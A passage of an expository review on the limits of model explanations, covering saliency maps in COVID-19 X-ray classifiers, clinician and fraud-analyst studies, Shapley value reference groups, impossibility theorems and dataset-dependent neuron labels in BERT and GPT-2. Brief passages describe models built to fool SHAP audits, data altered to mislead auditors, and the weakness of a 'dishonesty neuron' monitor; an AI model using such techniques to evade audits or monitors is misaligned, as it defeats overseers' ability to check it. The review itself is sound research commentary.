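DeGrave and colleagues then trained image-generating networks to make X-rays without COVID-19 look like X-rays with it, and the reverse. The networks changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but also added or removed letters and altered the image borders. This gave the researchers a second source of evidence that didn't depend on saliency maps.

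Finally, they edited the X-rays. Swapping the letters between an image with COVID-19 and one without moved the prediction in the direction the new letters suggested, and significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the collarbones to the top of the image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

The maps helped here because the researchers were asking about the model and its training data, not about one patient. They could look for patterns across many images, and they knew enough about the sources to recognise a suspicious pattern. Most importantly, they used the maps to choose an experiment and based their conclusion on its results. A doctor with one patient and one heat map can't do this, and not all researchers do. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024) found maps that highlighted wires, tubes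 and annotations, but could conclude only that these were possible shortcuts.

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) distinguishes two tasks that an opaque medical model can make harder: ensuring that the model works beyond its training data, and helping a clinician decide when to overrule it. The COVID-19 study served the first task and Jabbour and colleagues tested the second, so their results are compatible.

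Grote also describes a rival view, reliabilism, which holds that accuracy matters more than explanation and that hospitals should judge a model as they judge a drug, by whether it works. The COVID-19 study partly supports this view, because testing at new hospitals exposed a problem. But DeGrave and colleagues also found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the angle of the X-ray equally well in both sets of data. If either correlates with COVID-19 in both sets, a model could rely on it and still pass the test at a new hospital.

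### Good explanations of bad advice

A clinically accurate explanation can make wrong advice more convincing. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students, none of them specialist radiologists, to judge 80 chest X-rays each. A model suggested one finding for each X-ray, and the researchers chose the cases so that 70% of the suggestions were right. Participants saw 20 suggestions with no explanation, 20 with a saliency map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was medically correct.

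Averaged over all cases, the four conditions did not differ significantly, but maps helped people when a good map came with correct advice or a poor map came with incorrect advice. With the other two combinations, people who saw a map were 4.9 percentage points less accurate than people who saw no explanation. A clinician cannot know beforehand which combination they have.

Written explanations were more persuasive than maps. When the advice was wrong, people who saw only text were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only a map. If the text was in the more medically accurate half, they were 10.1% more likely to accept the wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. When the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice, text and map together worked best, beating text alone by 7.1 points and a map alone by 4.5.

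Participants nevertheless ranked text explanations highest and saliency maps lowest, even below having no explanation. They thought the model with maps was 17% less accurate than the model with text, although the same classifier made the predictions in every condition. Asking clinicians which explanation they like is therefore a poor way to find out which one helps them.

The reader's skill may also matter. Kayser and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues in which visual explanations improved diagnosis by physicians who were not specialists in the task. They also cite work by Tang and colleagues from the same year, in which maps did not improve detection of lung nodules.

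Studies from 2025 and 2026 make the evidence more mixed but do not overturn it. The most favourable is *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), in which 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% with a model's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also had explanations. The difference was statistically significant, but 20 dermatologists did worse with explanations, while 34 did better. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025), clinicians diagnosing genetic conditions from photographs of faces found the model and its saliency maps useful, especially when these agreed with their own reasoning, but the support had little effect on their overall performance.

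A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), found that clinicians generally rated heat maps well, but that the most rigorous studies were less encouraging about performance. In one, 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with a model and 88.5% with a model and SmoothGrad maps. The review does not count the difference between the last two figures as an improvement. When the surgeons changed a decision because of an explanation, 31% of the changes were for the worse.

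*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 57 studies and found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the model's competence. Three of those 11 still reported problems such as over-reliance, particularly when an explanation was very reassuring or time was short. A well-designed explanation can make some clinicians a few points more accurate, but the evidence that it helps them notice when a model is systematically wrong is still weak.

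### Data scientists and fraud analysts

Data scientists also misread explanations. Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, along with one of two popular explanation tools. The researchers had planted errors in the data, such as changing the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in the predictions at that age. Only four participants noticed the age problem, and only one noticed that three categories of federal worker were the same.

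In that exercise and a survey of 197 more data scientists, few participants could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. Some trusted the tools because they were publicly available. Participants also tended to favour deploying a model even when the researchers showed them nonsensical explanations, though this tendency was weaker among more experienced participants.

Ehsan and Riedl (2024) use the term "explainability pitfalls" for unintended harmful effects of explanations. In one experiment, people watched videos of robots crossing a field of boulders and lava. One robot's explanation consisted of unlabelled numbers, its estimates of how good each possible action was. The researchers had included these numbers only as a baseline for comparison, but people with a background in AI thought they showed logical reasoning and would be useful later. People without that background thought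 the robot must be intelligent because they couldn't understand it.

If meaningless explanations can impress people, an experiment should include them as a control. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues did this in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024), when they repeated an earlier study of online payment fraud that had found explanations made analysts more accurate. They used the same three professional analysts but made the task more like their real job. Fraud made up 15% of the transactions instead of 50%, and the analysts could pass a doubtful case to a senior colleague.

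Amarasinghe and colleagues also changed the measure of success from accuracy to the percentage of possible revenue that the analysts' decisions lost, with an allowance for the long-term costs of fraud and of turning away honest customers. Accuracy is misleading when fraud is rare, because someone who approved every transaction would be 85% accurate, and a $10 mistake counts the same as a $1,000 one. Each condition covered 500 transactions.

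| Information shown | Accuracy (%) | Revenue lost (%) | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 76.6 | 9.5 | 79.2 |
| With the model's risk score | 82.2 | 8.9 | 51.3 |
| With score and TreeSHAP explanation | 81.9 | 9.7 | 67.3 |
| With score and TreeInterpreter explanation | 80.9 | 10.0 | 65.6 |
| With score and LIME explanation | 83.2 | 11.6 | 57.7 |
| With score and random explanation | 82.7 | 9.0 | 56.3 |
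| With score and irrelevant explanation | 81.2 | 9.7 | 62.2 |

Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that the attribution methods TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME improved decisions. Explanations that listed details at random did at least as well on revenue as the real ones. LIME had the highest accuracy in the table but also the largest loss of revenue, so it could be judged best or worst depending on the measure.

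The study had only three analysts, so it could have missed a modest benefit. All three also worked in broadly the same order, from the transaction alone to explanations, so practice may account for some of the differences in speed. But practice should have made them faster with explanations, and they still took longer with them than with the risk score alone.

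## How the reference group changes a Shapley explanation

It is a mistake to say that income was the main reason a model refused someone a loan without naming the reference group. Many attributions explain why a prediction differs from the average prediction for a reference group. With a different group, another input may have the largest attribution.

The choice of reference group affects Shapley values, one of the most popular kinds of attribution for tabular data. TreeSHAP, one of the methods that did not help the fraud analysts, computes Shapley values.

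### How Shapley values work

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way for the players in a cooperative game to divide what they earn together. Researchers later applied it to models by treating the inputs as the players and the prediction as the earnings.

Suppose a model predicts the chance that an applicant will repay a loan, using income and job tenure. The average prediction for the reference group is 20%. It becomes 50% if we know only the applicant's income, 30% if we know only their tenure, and 90% if we know both. A Shapley explanation divides the difference of 70 percentage points between the two inputs. If we reveal income first, it adds 30 points and tenure adds 40. If we reveal tenure first, it adds 10 and income adds 60. Averaging over the two orders gives income 45 points and tenure 25.

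With d inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = (1/d!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every possible order, S is the set of inputs revealed before i, and v(S) is the average prediction when we know only the inputs in S. The values always add up to the gap between the prediction and the reference average:

φ₁ + … + φ_d = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Here f(x) is the prediction for the case at hand and E[f(X)] is the average prediction over the reference distribution.

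In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues point out that Shapley values can be read as explaining why the model gave this prediction rather than the average one. The average prediction is then the foil, in Miller's sense, and it can be an odd one because there may be no real case with that prediction.

Shapley's method is the only division that obeys three rules. Inputs that always contribute equally get equal scores, an input that never contributes gets zero, and when two games are added together, each input's score is the sum of its scores in the two games. Kumar and colleagues doubt that the last rule suits models that do more than add up their inputs. If a model multiplies independent inputs that each average zero, every input gets the same score, whatever its value. For example, with inputs of 1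 and 10, the prediction is 10 and each input gets a score of 5.

### One goalkeeper and three reference groups

Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021), in *Do Not Explain Without Context*, trained a model to predict footballers' values using data from the FIFA 19 video game. They explained its prediction for the goalkeeper Yuriy Lodygin, whose rating for reflexes was 82. When the reference group was all players, his reflexes made the largest positive contribution to his predicted value. The contribution was smaller but still positive when the reference group was all goalkeepers, and negative when it was the most valuable goalkeepers.

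In a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, an input's Shapley value is usually its weight times the difference between its value and the reference group's average. The table uses a weight of 0.1 for reflexes and invented averages for the three groups.

| Reference group | Average reflexes | Contribution of reflexes |
|---|---|---|
| All players | 16 | 0.1 × (82 − 16) = +6.6 |
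| All goalkeepers | 65 | 0.1 × (82 − 65) = +1.7 |
| Best goalkeepers | 88 | 0.1 × (82 − 88) = −0.6 |

All three numbers are correct. The +6.6 helps to explain why he is worth more than typical footballers, most of whom never need to save a shot. The −0.6 helps to explain why he is worth less than the best players in his position, a comparison more useful to a coach. None of the three means that better reflexes would lower his value, since the weight on reflexes is always 0.1.

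### Loan applicants and a vanishing trend

Woźnica and colleagues found the same effect in a model that used ten facts about customers' finances to predict who would fall behind on a loan. They explained its prediction for one customer, who had defaulted even though the prediction was close to the median.

Monthly income was the most important input when the reference group was all customers or only those who had repaid. These two explanations were similar because most customers in the data had repaid. When the reference group was customers who had defaulted, income mattered less than the number of times the customer had been 90 days late and the share of available credit in use. The contribution of credit use also changed sign.

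Woźnica and colleagues recommend the comparison with defaulters in this case. The customer defaulted, so the bank would want to know why the model hadn't predicted a higher risk. A customer who asks how to get a loan needs a comparison with people who repaid.

They also built a toy model to show that complexity is not the cause. Its credit score is 5/3 of wages plus 2/3 of savings. Defaulters average 25 for wages and 40 for savings, while payers average 75 for wages and 60 for savings. The customer has wages of 40 and savings of 35. The paper lists savings before wages, but its results follow only if wages come first, as they do here. The table assumes nine in ten customers defaulted.

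| Reference group | Wages | Savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | +16.7 | −4.7 | +12.0 |
| Defaulters | +25.0 | −3.3 | +21.7 |
| Payers | −58.3 | −16.7 | −75.0 |

Wages are the customer's greatest strength compared with everyone, but the greatest weakness compared with people who repaid. A report that gave only the top row might lead the customer to work on savings, although wages are the larger shortfall.

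Other kinds of explanation depend on the data too. A partial dependence curve shows how a model's average prediction changes as we vary one input and leave the others as they are in a dataset. Woźnica and colleagues drew one for a model of heart disease, and the predicted risk rose steadily with the input. When they altered the dataset slightly, the upward trend disappeared, even though each column's distribution looked almost the same and the predictions changed by only 0.07 on average.

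They made these changes with a technique designed to distort the curve, so the example shows that a company could mislead an auditor without changing the model, but not that such reversals often happen by accident. Woźnica and colleagues advise the auditor to specify the data, and suggest the training set because it has a definite link to the model.

### Filling in the inputs that are not yet known

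Choosing a reference group is not enough to fix a Shapley value. The calculation also needs values for the inputs it has not yet revealed. Suppose it has revealed an applicant's income but not the time in the current job. Marginal sampling borrows the job from any member of the reference group, while conditional sampling borrows it only from members with a similar income. The two methods agree if the inputs are independent, but income and time in a job usually aren't. (Many papers call marginal sampling "interventional" and conditional sampling "observational".)

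*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues for marginal sampling using a model that copies its first input and ignores its second. In the data, both inputs are 0 half the time and both are 1 the other half. When both are 1, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is ½, which leaves ½ to divide between the inputs. Marginal sampling gives all of it to the first input. Conditional sampling gives ¼ to each, because knowing the second input tells us the first, even though the model never uses the second.

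Janzing and colleagues argue that we want to know what a program does with the numbers it receives. If someone changes one number as it enters the program, the others stay the same, however closely they are related in the world. Marginal sampling simulates this kind of change. The 2017 paper that introduced SHAP, a widely used software package for Shapley values, defined the values with conditional sampling but used marginal sampling as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues think this approximation is itself the right quantity.

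Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. Marginal sampling can create impossible cases. For example, if one column is the product of two others, replacing it separately means it no longer equals their product, and the model was never trained on such cases. In 2020 Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the artificial cases SHAP creates, so the explanations looked fair.

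Conditional sampling avoids impossible cases, but it requires estimating how every subset of the inputs relates to the rest. Duplicated information also changes the scores. Suppose the loan example at the start of this section used conditional sampling, and the bank added a second column that repeated the time in the current job. Income's score would rise from 45 points to 50, and each job column would get 10, although the predictions would stay the same. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model if only one included a duplicate of a sensitive input.

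In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that marginal and conditional sampling each have their uses. Marginal sampling is true to the model because it always gives a score of zero to an input the model ignores, while conditional sampling is true to the data because it shares credit among inputs that carry the same information.

A linear model that predicts whether people will die within five years illustrates the difference between marginal and conditional sampling. The model did not use body mass index, so body mass index scored zero with marginal sampling. With conditional sampling it received some credit because it correlates with inputs that the model did use, such as waist size. That credit would mislead someone who wants to know what the model computes, but it could help an auditor who suspects that a bank has removed a protected characteristic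 from its model and kept a close substitute.

Chen and colleagues then compared the two methods on loan applicants. They ranked the inputs by score and replaced them one by one with their averages. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. But this is a weak test, because in a linear model the marginal score is exactly the effect of replacing an input with its average.

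Their other task was to find genes that affect how a cancer responds to a drug. They used real measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with leukaemia, but simulated the drug response from 40 of those genes so that they knew the right answer. Conditional sampling found more of the 40 genes than marginal sampling did. The model used a few genes from each correlated group, and conditional sampling gave some of the credit to the others. A different type of linear model, which spreads weight across correlated genes during training, had a similar effect with marginal sampling. Researchers can therefore sometimes solve the problem by changing the model instead of the explanation.

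### What the impossibility theorems prove

A positive Shapley value doesn't mean that raising the input would raise the prediction, though people often read it that way. In a counterexample from Kumar and colleagues, a model predicts 2 − (x − 1)², and x has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 in the reference group, so the average prediction is 0. Someone with x = 1 gets a prediction of 2, so the Shapley value of x is +2. But 2 is the highest prediction the model can make, so any change in x would lower the prediction.

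In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove that this problem extends to every attribution method that is complete and linear, including Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. Completeness means that the scores add up to the prediction minus the reference average. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

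Suppose a user wants to tell which of two ways a model behaves near a particular case, such as whether the prediction rises or falls with income. The user sees only the attribution and applies some rule to decide. Let specificity be the chance that the rule is right when the prediction rises, and sensitivity the chance that it is right when the prediction falls, each for the model that is hardest to judge. The theorem states that

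specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, which already reaches this limit.

The proof relies on being able to change a model far from the case being explained. With a single input, the score is the prediction minus the reference average. Suppose one model rises near the case and another falls. Changing each model elsewhere shifts its reference average, so we can give both models the same score. A user then can't tell from the score which model produced it.

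The theorem assumes that the input varies continuously around the case and that the reference includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the case with a piecewise linear function elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU neural networks meet this last condition.

This result covers the worst case, and training might rarely produce such models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method to infer whether raising an input would raise the prediction, and whether the model was sensitive to that input. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

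The theorem shows that Shapley values do not in general answer questions about what happens near the case. It does not show that they are miscalculated or that they fail to explain the gap from the reference average. But people do use them to answer questions about what happens near the case. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded from Shapley values near zero that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. That inference is unsafe because a Shapley value can be zero even if the output is sensitive to the input.

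The theorem does not apply to linear models. If a coach knows that the goalkeeper model is linear and that the reference average is 88, dividing −0.6 by 82 − 88 gives the weight of 0.1. Without the reference average, the coach could not recover the weight. The theorem also does not apply to gradients for very small changes, because a gradient measures the slope at the case itself.

The most general solution is to run the model many times with the input changed. Assuming a limit on how fast the output can change, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a model is sensitive to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms and a better than 90% chance of detection. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for much simpler functions with one group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring groups of inputs rather than individual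 inputs.

### When methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used attributions. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They didn't mind if the numbers differed but expected the methods to agree on which inputs mattered most, in what order and in which direction.

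Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted whether defendants would reoffend, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the seven inputs in partly opposite orders for several defendants. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same positions. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely when both scored the same large regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation was only 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels.

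We should expect some of this disagreement. On the data about defendants, gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and input-times-gradient agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Unlike the first pair, the second pair also factors in each input's distance from a baseline. For the same reason, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends checking that two methods explain the same output and use the same reference and sampling before treating a difference as a real conflict.

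Practitioners seem to lack a reliable way to make this check. In 86% of responses in a follow-up study by Krishna and colleagues, data scientists either relied on arbitrary rules, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Choosing the most faithful explanation may not help either, because measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. One common measure keeps only the inputs that an explanation selects and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Another deletes those inputs and checks whether the prediction changes. For the graph that contained two patterns, either of which was enough for its class, an explanation that selects one pattern does well on the first check and badly on the second. Shanklin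 and colleagues argue that the purpose of the explanation has to justify the choice of measure.

### Choosing and reporting a reference

US lenders that turn down an applicant must give the main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Official guidance on this rule, Regulation B, describes several ways to select the reasons, according to *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026). A lender may compare the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, or with all applicants.

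Sudjianto and Burakov simulated a refused applicant who had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53% of the available revolving credit, such as credit cards. When they compared the applicant with a broad sample of people who had only just passed, the missed payments were the main reason for the refusal. They then kept the same model and compared the same applicant with people who had passed despite payment histories more like the applicant's. These people used 27% of their credit on average, and credit use became the main reason.

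Choosing a reference group that shares a characteristic with the applicant tends to remove that characteristic from the explanation. This is useful if everyone already knows about it, as with a goalkeeper's position. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) takes this further and explains a prediction by comparison with a single similar case. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) chooses reference data that resemble the unusual reading being explained. But close matching could also hide the most important reason, and a lender might prefer to tell applicants about their credit cards rather than about something harder to defend.

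An audit for discrimination needs a reference that fits its purpose. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) compares each candidate with a member of an advantaged group instead of an average candidate. It argues that comparing with an average candidate could show bias in a decision that used no protected information. That argument seems weak, because with marginal sampling an input that the model ignores scores zero against either reference. The choice is still good, since the audit is meant to test whether the model would have treated the candidate differently as a member of the advantaged group.

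An auditor who compares explanations for two people should use the same reference for both, as *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) recommends. Suppose their incomes are 60 and 62. With a shared reference of 50, the differences are 10 and 12, and the gap of 2 comes entirely from their incomes. If the second person's reference were 40, the average for another group, the second difference would be 22. The gap would then be 12, and 10 of that would come from using different references.

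*RelShap* (2026) argues that using the training data or the full dataset as the reference makes little difference, as long as the two have similar distributions. That is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to a choice between defaulters and payers, whose distributions differ by design. An auditor also can't avoid the problem by looking for a neutral reference because, according to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), tabular data rarely have one.

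Software can also change the reference without the user noticing. To save time, some versions of SHAP summarise the reference data as a few clusters. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that these clusters are a different reference distribution with its own Shapley values, so the result is not just a rougher estimate of the original values.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* includes the reference and the sampling method in its ten-item reporting checklist. It treats dependence on the reference as a fault only if researchers don't state the reference or if they present one result as the only correct one. A lender could meet that standard by writing "compared with applicants who just passed, your income lowered your score the most".

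A lender that only has to disclose its reference group can still try several and report the most convenient one. An auditor can prevent this by fixing the reference group and the sampling method before seeing any results, and by asking for a second reference group to see whether the main reason changes. To find out what an applicant could do to get the loan, the auditor should change the application and run the model again.

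## A BERT neuron whose apparent meaning changed with the dataset

The name a researcher gives a neuron depends on the text they searched, just as a Shapley value depends on the reference group. If the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly are all questions about songs, the researcher calls it a song neuron, but that name may be wrong for other kinds of text.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that the apparent meaning of neuron 221 in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, depended on the dataset. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated the neuron most contained song titles. In text based on Wikipedia, the top sentences described historical events with dates, and in novels they shared a third pattern. A researcher who had searched only one of these sources would have confidently described the neuron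 by that source's pattern alone.

### Neurons, random directions and random sentences

BERT turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Bolukbasi and colleagues took the final-layer embeddings of 624,712 sentences from four datasets and treated each position in the list as a neuron. They also looked at directions that combine many positions. If x is a sentence's embedding and d is a direction, the activation along that direction is

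a = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + xₙdₙ

Neuron 221 is the direction in which d₂₂₁ is 1 and every other d is 0. A random direction has random numbers in every position, so it combines all the neurons.

The researchers collected the top-activating sentences for 25 neurons and 33 random directions. As a further control, they drew 29 sets of sentences at random. Two of the six annotators read each set and looked for a pattern.

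| Sentences shown | Sets in which annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top-activating for a neuron | 80% |
| Top-activating for a random direction | 82% |
| Drawn at random | 14% |

Across the four datasets, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Some neurons may really be polysemantic, responding to both song titles and dated events, for example. A more serious problem is that annotators found a clear meaning just as often in the top sentences for random directions, which nothing about BERT singles out. A convincing description is therefore no evidence that a neuron is special.

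Annotators only occasionally found patterns in the random sentences, which rules out the simplest explanation, that people see patterns in anything. The patterns they found in the other sets were mostly real similarities between sentences. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that the paper gives no confidence intervals. The samples are too small for the difference between 80% and 82% to be meaningful, but the gap between either figure and 14% is too large to be due to chance.

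The result shows that what BERT learned about songs or history need not correspond to single neurons. It doesn't show that BERT learned nothing, because these random directions came from a trained network.

### Why the extreme sentences look alike

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion to how BERT arranges sentences. Each sentence's embedding can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Sentences from different datasets lie in largely separate regions, and nearby sentences tend to resemble each other.

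If the space were a flat map, Quora questions might fill a region in the west, with songs along its northern edge and cooking in the south. Wikipedia sentences might fill another region farther east, with dated battles along its northern edge and insects in the south. If a neuron activates more strongly the farther north a sentence lies, it will look like a song neuron to someone who searches only Quora and a battle neuron to someone who searches only Wikipedia.

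Even a direction chosen at random, say north-east, can produce what looks like a meaningful pattern. The most extreme Quora questions in that direction come from the corner between songs and exams, and might be about music exams. Some part of the region always lies farthest out, and the sentences there are neighbours, so they have something in common, unlike sentences picked from all over the map.

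The map makes this look more inevitable than it is. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two sentences can lie equally far along one direction and still be far apart in the others. The geometry makes the illusion possible, but the evidence that it is common in BERT is the 82% figure.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Some directions could still have a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of concept that a direction might follow.

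- A global concept follows the direction in every dataset. On the map, this would mean that sentences became more musical as one moved north, whether they came from Quora, Wikipedia or a novel.
- A dataset-level concept follows the direction throughout one dataset but not in others. Quora questions might become steadily more musical towards the north while Wikipedia sentences did not.
- A local concept appears only in a small part of the space. The northernmost Quora questions might be about songs even though, everywhere else, moving north had nothing to do with music.

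Global, dataset-level and local concepts can all produce the same top-activating sentences in one dataset. A researcher has to search other datasets to tell whether a concept is global. Telling a dataset-level concept from a local one requires looking at sentences with middling and low activations as well as the top ones.

There is some evidence for global concepts. The researchers checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose, and found a steady trend in all four datasets for 1.9% of neuron-word pairs. So a few neurons do seem to track the same word across different kinds of text, but any given neuron probably doesn't.

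### How far the result extends

Most later work has tried to name neurons inside a network's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), rather than positions in a final embedding like BERT's. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why the difference matters. If the next step in a network only multiplies an embedding by weights, we could rotate the embedding's axes, reverse the rotation in those weights, and get exactly the same output. Concepts then have no reason to line up with the axes. Inside an MLP, however, each neuron applies its own non-linear function, such as a ReLU. Rotating the axes there would change the output, which gives concepts some reason to line up with single neurons.

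The positions in an embedding are not quite arbitrary in practice, although we might expect them to do no better than random directions. Anthropic's *Privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* tentatively attributes the departure from randomness to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales each position's updates separately. We should not apply the BERT result directly to MLP neurons, which researchers in 2026 found easier to interpret than many had assumed.

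A neuron's apparent meaning can depend on the dataset in other models too. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled 123 neurons in a scene-recognition network, using two collections of photographs in which people had marked the objects. About half the neurons got very different labels from the two collections. For example, neuron 239 was labelled "pool table" with one and "horse" with the other. The researchers checked whether these neurons were responding to both objects, but the second object usually scored too low to count as a match.

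Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing photographs similar to the ones the network learned from. That is sensible for describing ordinary behaviour, but less helpful for predicting what a model will do with unfamiliar inputs, which is often the concern in safety work.

Another option is to search a more varied dataset. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that promote one particular next word and took its examples from The Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets. The top examples for each case came from at least two of these datasets, so a consistent pattern was less likely to reflect just one of them. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could return if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text. Searching a more varied dataset also still shows only the examples that activate the neuron most strongly.

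Varied data also can't reveal what a neuron does when it is weakly active. Elhage and colleagues redesigned part of a language model to make its neurons easier to understand. To test the design, evaluators spent a minute or two on each neuron, typically reading 20 passages that activated it strongly. They counted the neuron as interpretable if one rule covered at least 80% of its strongest activations. The share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to 60% in most of the models. The researchers later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about this measure, because a neuron can respond to one thing when strongly active and to others when weakly active.

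A neuron's weaker activations can affect the network's output. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) found that a neuron's influence was spread fairly evenly across all inputs, not concentrated in the few that activate it most. The paper proposes describing a neuron as a weighted mix of concepts, such as some amount of "dog" plus some amount of "pet".

### GPT-4 describes the neurons of GPT-2

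By 2023, researchers were using language models to name neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019.

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how Bills and colleagues explained neurons in GPT-2. They ran 60,000 short excerpts from GPT-2's training data through the model. For each neuron, they picked the five excerpts with its highest activations. GPT-4 read these, along with the neuron's activation on every word or part of a word, and wrote a short description. A second copy of GPT-4 used only the description to predict the neuron's activations on other excerpts. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, with 1 for a perfect match.

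More than 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8. But OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. It also warned that even a high-scoring description might fail on unfamiliar text, because it described only a correlation. OpenAI hoped eventually to use such methods to find safety problems in its largest models, but said the methods were still far from revealing behaviour like dishonesty. A monitor based on a supposed "dishonesty neuron" could miss dishonesty in any kind of text that nobody had searched.

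*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes how the researchers also tried directions other than single neurons, starting from random directions and repeatedly adjusting each one to fit GPT-4's description better. In one layer, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The comparison favors the directions because the procedure selected for high scores, but it does mean that a neuron's good score doesn't show that the neuron is the natural thing to describe.

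### Testing GPT-4's descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. For each one they gathered two sets of sentences. One set contained words or phrases that fitted the description, and the other contained text that activated the neuron. They then calculated

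precision = (fitting text that activates the neuron) / (all fitting text)

recall = (fitting text that activates the neuron) / (all text that activates the neuron)

Average precision was 0.64, so about a third of the text that fitted a description did not activate the neuron. Average recall was 0.50, so half of the text that activated the neuron did not fit the description. One neuron that GPT-4 had linked to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Within this group, descriptions with higher GPT-4 scores did no better on the test.

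A made-up example from Huang and colleagues shows how a bad description can get a high score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but the description says "2000 and 2001". The scoring used ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. The mistake can show up only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If a fraction p of all excerpts do, the chance of including at least one is

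1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

When one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the scoring will fail to reveal the mistake about 99.5% of the time. If a researcher tests both years equally often, precision falls to 0.50 and the mistake is obvious.

The test by Huang and colleagues was strict in one respect: it counted any activation above zero, so a description that fitted only the strong activations would score lower for missing the weak ones. That seems fair if someone intends to rely on the description, but it means the low scores do not show that GPT-4 misread the examples it was given.

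Huang and colleagues then used activation patching to test whether the neurons affected GPT-2's output as their descriptions suggested. For example, GPT-2 completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, replacing its activation with the one from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. Since many neurons had similar descriptions, the researchers patched them in groups, on tasks involving numbers, verb tenses and capital cities.

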